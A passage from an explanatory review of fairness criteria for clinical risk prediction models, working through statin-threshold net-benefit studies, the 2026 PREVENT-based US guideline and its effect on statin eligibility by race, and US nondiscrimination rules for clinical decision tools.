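Foryciarz and colleagues did not calculate how much the shifted thresholds would harm patients. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) did so in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, using a much larger dataset of Optum insurance claims from 2007 to 2019. It covered 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease and no statin prescription. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or fatal coronary disease within ten years.

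Follow-up ended before ten years for about 82% of these people, because they left the insurer, died or started a statin. Counting them all as healthy would greatly understate the risk. The researchers instead used only people whose outcome was known and gave more weight to those who had been unlikely to remain in follow-up. This works only if, among people with similar records, leaving follow-up is unrelated to future heart disease. Starting a statin may not meet this condition, since doctors prescribe statins to patients they are worried about, sometimes for reasons that don't appear in insurance claims.

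To measure benefit, the researchers needed to know how much a statin helps. They assumed that a moderate dose lowers LDL cholesterol by 43%, which is about 1.29 mmol/L for the average person in their data (3.01 × 0.43). Trials suggest that each 1 mmol/L reduction lowers risk by 22%, so the total reduction is

1 − 0.78^1.29 = 27.5%

LDL levels were almost unrelated to predicted risk in this population, so the analysis applied the same 27.5% reduction in risk to everyone. Treating a patient with risk s then prevents 0.275s events on average. If the harm of treatment is the same for every patient, it must equal the benefit at the threshold. For a threshold of 7.5%, the harm is 0.275 × 0.075, or about 0.021. The threshold therefore implies that ten years of statins are about as bad as a 2.1% chance of a heart attack or stroke.

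The net benefit of treating a group of patients is therefore

0.275 × (share treated) × (average risk of the treated − t)

This measure simplifies to the ordinary net benefit multiplied by 0.275(1 − t), so the two rank models in the same order at a given threshold. The new measure has a more useful unit, events prevented per person after subtracting the harm of treatment.

The formula also shows what each group would gain if doctors simply treated everyone. The last column applies it to the published incidence.

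| Group | People | Ten-year incidence | Net benefit of treating everyone at t = 7.5%, in events per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 165,198 | 8.3% | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 433,238 | 10.4% | 8.0 |
| White | 3,886,169 | 11.0% | 9.6 |
| Other | 880,116 | 11.5% | 11.0 |
| Black | 438,144 | 13.6% | 16.8 |

Prescribing statins to everyone satisfies equalized odds, but it would help Black patients a lot and do very little for Asian patients, many of whom are below the threshold.

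### What the alternatives to ordinary training achieved

Pfohl and colleagues trained an ordinary model on everyone's data and compared it with five alternatives: a separate model for each group, penalties on differences between groups in average error or in AUROC, and worst-group training based on either measure. They compared the models for groups defined by race, sex, or both, and for people with and without diabetes, kidney disease, or rheumatoid arthritis.

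The ordinary model usually had the highest AUROC in every group. Models trained separately for each group came close when the group was large, while those trained with the penalties or worst-group training often did much worse. No alternative consistently had a higher net benefit than the ordinary model at the 7.5% or 20% threshold, although separate models and the AUROC version of worst-group training did slightly better for some groups.

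Those small gains came from better calibration. The ordinary model somewhat overestimated risk, so a score of 7.5% meant an actual risk below 7.5%, and some alternatives happened to correct this. When the researchers moved each group's threshold to the score at which the actual risk was 7.5% or 20%, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group. Their graphs show net benefit with 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples of the test patients. Including those intervals, the alternatives fall short of the ordinary model by up to roughly 3 events per 1,000 people at the 7.5% threshold and 10 per 1,000 at 20%.

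In a second experiment, they penalized violations of equalized odds across ten groups defined by race and sex, using the distribution-matching penalty from the earlier Stanford study. As the penalty weight λ rose, AUROC fell in every group. The smallest penalties improved calibration, again by correcting the overestimates, and left net benefit about the same. Large penalties clearly lowered net benefit in every racial group.

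With the strongest penalties, the scores clustered around the overall incidence of about 11%, as probably happened in the Stanford readmission model. Nearly everyone's score then fell between the treatment thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, so a doctor would treat almost everyone at the lower threshold and almost nobody at the higher one.

Most of the lost net benefit came from miscalibration, which led to treatment at the wrong level of risk, and less came from ranking patients poorly. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for the miscalibration recovered most of the loss, but it also brought back differences in error rates at least as large as those under the ordinary model. A hospital therefore could not have both equal error rates and well-chosen thresholds, and if it chose the thresholds well, the only remaining effect of the penalty was a lower AUROC.

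This is stronger evidence against equalized odds than the drop in AUROC alone, though it depends on a simple model of statins' effects. The researchers did not observe anyone's response to treatment and instead assumed the same 27.5% reduction in risk and the same harm for every group. They also calculated the adjusted thresholds from the test data. A hospital would have to estimate them from its own patients, and its estimates would be less accurate, especially for small groups.

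If net benefit is the goal, a developer could also train a model to maximize it directly, as Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) tried in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*. Net benefit changes only when a patient's score crosses the threshold, so a small change to the model's weights usually has no effect on it and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust them. They first trained the model in the usual way, then replaced the abrupt jump at the threshold with a smooth curve and made it steeper in stages.

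On data from 3,781 people in the Framingham heart study, this slightly lowered the net benefit of logistic regression at all three thresholds tested, for example from 0.0967 to 0.0948 at 10%. Across 44 other datasets, it may have helped logistic regression a little, but it gave more flexible models no clear advantage. Recalibrating the ordinary Framingham regression near the 5% threshold raised its net benefit from 0.1271 to 0.1274, a tiny gain but one of the few whose confidence interval excluded zero. The researchers did not compare demographic groups. Still, as in the work of Pfohl and colleagues, ordinary training followed by attention to calibration was hard to beat.

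### When one threshold is not enough

The argument for a single threshold fails if treatment is more valuable or more harmful in one group than in another. In the published version of their paper, Pfohl and colleagues call equal value across groups a strong assumption, and suggest that the analysis could be extended to account for the preferences of groups or individual patients. They also warn that calibration does not guarantee a useful model. A model that gave every Black patient in the Optum data a risk of 13.6% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but it would lead doctors to treat people at very low risk along with those who need a statin most.

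Label bias is a more serious problem. Suppose that insurance records miss a third of the heart attacks and strokes in one group, perhaps because its members have less access to hospitals. A model that agrees perfectly with the records gives a patient with a true risk of 9% a score of 6%. With a threshold of 7.5%, members of this group whose true risk is between 7.5% and 11.25% go without a statin. As with the care-management software trained on cost, calibration tests would not reveal the problem. Pfohl and colleagues recommend finding out how the errors arise and testing the model against another outcome less likely to contain them.

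Limited capacity raises a different difficulty. Statins are plentiful, but a clinic may have places for only some of the patients who would benefit from a program. It then has to set its threshold above the best one, and a place for one group means one fewer for another. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a measure for this situation. Ordinary net benefit is zero for every untreated group, even if one has five times as much disease as another. Their version starts from the health of the group:

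subgroup net benefit = (1 − share who would develop the disease) + r × (ordinary net benefit)

Here r is the proportion by which treatment reduces risk. A group with no disease scores 1, and an untreated group in which everyone would fall ill scores 0. A decision-maker can then try to raise the score of the worst-off group, which applies the maximin principle to health instead of to a model's accuracy.

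They tested the measure on a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention program, using UK Biobank data on 477,558 people. They used a threshold of 15% and assumed the program reduces risk by 58%. The table gives each subgroup's net benefit per 10,000 people.

| Group | No program | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

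Every group gained, and the gap between White and Asian people narrowed by 48 (confidence interval 32 to 66). Referring a random 5% of people would have narrowed the gap by 25, but only because unnecessary referrals would have harmed White people more than Asian people. The model in the table used ethnicity as an input. A version without it underestimated risk for Asian people and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit, more than half of the 55 they gained in the table.

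When places are unlimited, the best policy for the worst-off group is also the best for everyone, because helping one group takes nothing from another. The two goals conflicted in Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' second example, lung cancer screening, when they allowed scans for only 3% of people. Using different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else could change that fifth's benefit by 4.2 units per 10,000 people, while reducing the benefit across the whole population by up to 0.8 units. They describe the overall differences as very small, but 0.8 is around 30% of what the program can achieve, since screening without a cap produced at most about 2.7 units of benefit on average, judging from their figures for each fifth. Some people would accept that loss to help the most deprived, but it is a real loss, and the decision-maker has to choose because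 the measure doesn't settle the question.

### The thresholds and equations now in use

The 7.5% and 20% thresholds, and the Pooled Cohort Equations they went with, are now out of date. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarize the 2026 US guideline, which replaces those equations with a new set called PREVENT. It uses these categories for people without cardiovascular disease whose LDL cholesterol is between 70 and 189 mg/dL:

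| Ten-year risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 with high LDL cholesterol or a 30-year risk of 10% or more |
| 3% to under 5% | Consider a statin after discussion with the patient |
| 5% to under 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19 unnecessary prescriptions to each justified one, compared with 12 at 7.5%. Much of the change in threshold compensates for the new guideline's switch to the PREVENT equations, so it is a smaller move towards treatment than it appears. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), PREVENT's risk estimates are about 40 to 50% lower than those from the old equations. A patient at 7.5% on the old equations would be at roughly 4% on PREVENT, below the new 5% threshold.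 The same source gives trial evidence that the benefits of statins exceed the harms once ten-year risk reaches 3%.

The old equations had separate versions for Black and White patients, while PREVENT leaves race out and adds kidney function. The usual argument for omitting race is that it is a social category, and that including it in a formula can make the effects of poverty, discrimination or poor access to care look like fixed biological differences. Diao, Buckley and colleagues agree in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (2026) that removing race addresses an important equity concern, but find that it also changes who gets a statin recommendation.

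They applied the old and new guidelines to data from a national health survey of 24,199 adults. They counted people who already took a statin or would qualify for one, first under the firm recommendations (thresholds of 7.5% on the old equations and 5% on PREVENT) and then under the broader criteria, which include 30-year risk.

| Group | Change under firm recommendations | Change under broader criteria |
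|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| White | −1.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Hispanic | −1.1 points | +12.1 points |
| Asian | −0.9 points | +11.0 points |
| All adults | −3.0 million people | +20.8 million people |

The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports another analysis of the same survey, which found an overall increase in eligibility of nearly 25 million people. Diao and colleagues attribute the pattern for Black adults mainly to the absence of the race term that had given them a higher starting risk. The researchers are concerned because Black adults in the US die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than White adults and are less likely to receive guideline-recommended statins.

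Whether Black patients are worse off depends on calibration, which this survey could not test because it did not follow people to see who had a heart attack. If the old equations overestimated Black patients' risk, some of those who lost a recommendation did not need a statin. If PREVENT underestimates their risk, a 5% threshold means that Black patients must reach a higher true risk than others before a statin is recommended. The British diabetes model without ethnicity made this kind of error for Asian people. In PREVENT, kidney function, blood pressure and diabetes may provide enough of the information lost by leaving out race, but testing this requires comparing its predictions with later events among Black patients, particularly at predicted risks near 3% and 5%.

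### US rules on clinical decision tools

Hospitals' choice of tools is also subject to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The 2024 final rule, available from GovInfo, has a section on "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers anything a provider uses to support clinical decisions, from software to a paper triage flowchart, so it would include both PREVENT and a neural network. Providers must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination in their use of these tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

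In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court has since struck down parts of the rule. The court held that the health department, HHS, had exceeded its authority by extending the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). The court did not base its ruling on decision tools, and HHS (2026) announced on June 1 that the rule's core protections remain in effect.

A hospital with a duty to identify and mitigate discrimination still has to choose a measure of fairness. In the statin studies, equalizing error rates disadvantaged the patients it was supposed to protect, though it may seem the safest choice because it is easy to explain to a regulator. Recalibration by racial group has more evidence behind it, but it makes a patient's score depend explicitly on race, which a hospital would need to justify. A race-free equation avoids that problem, but the hospital still has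 to check whether the equation underestimates risk for some of its patients.
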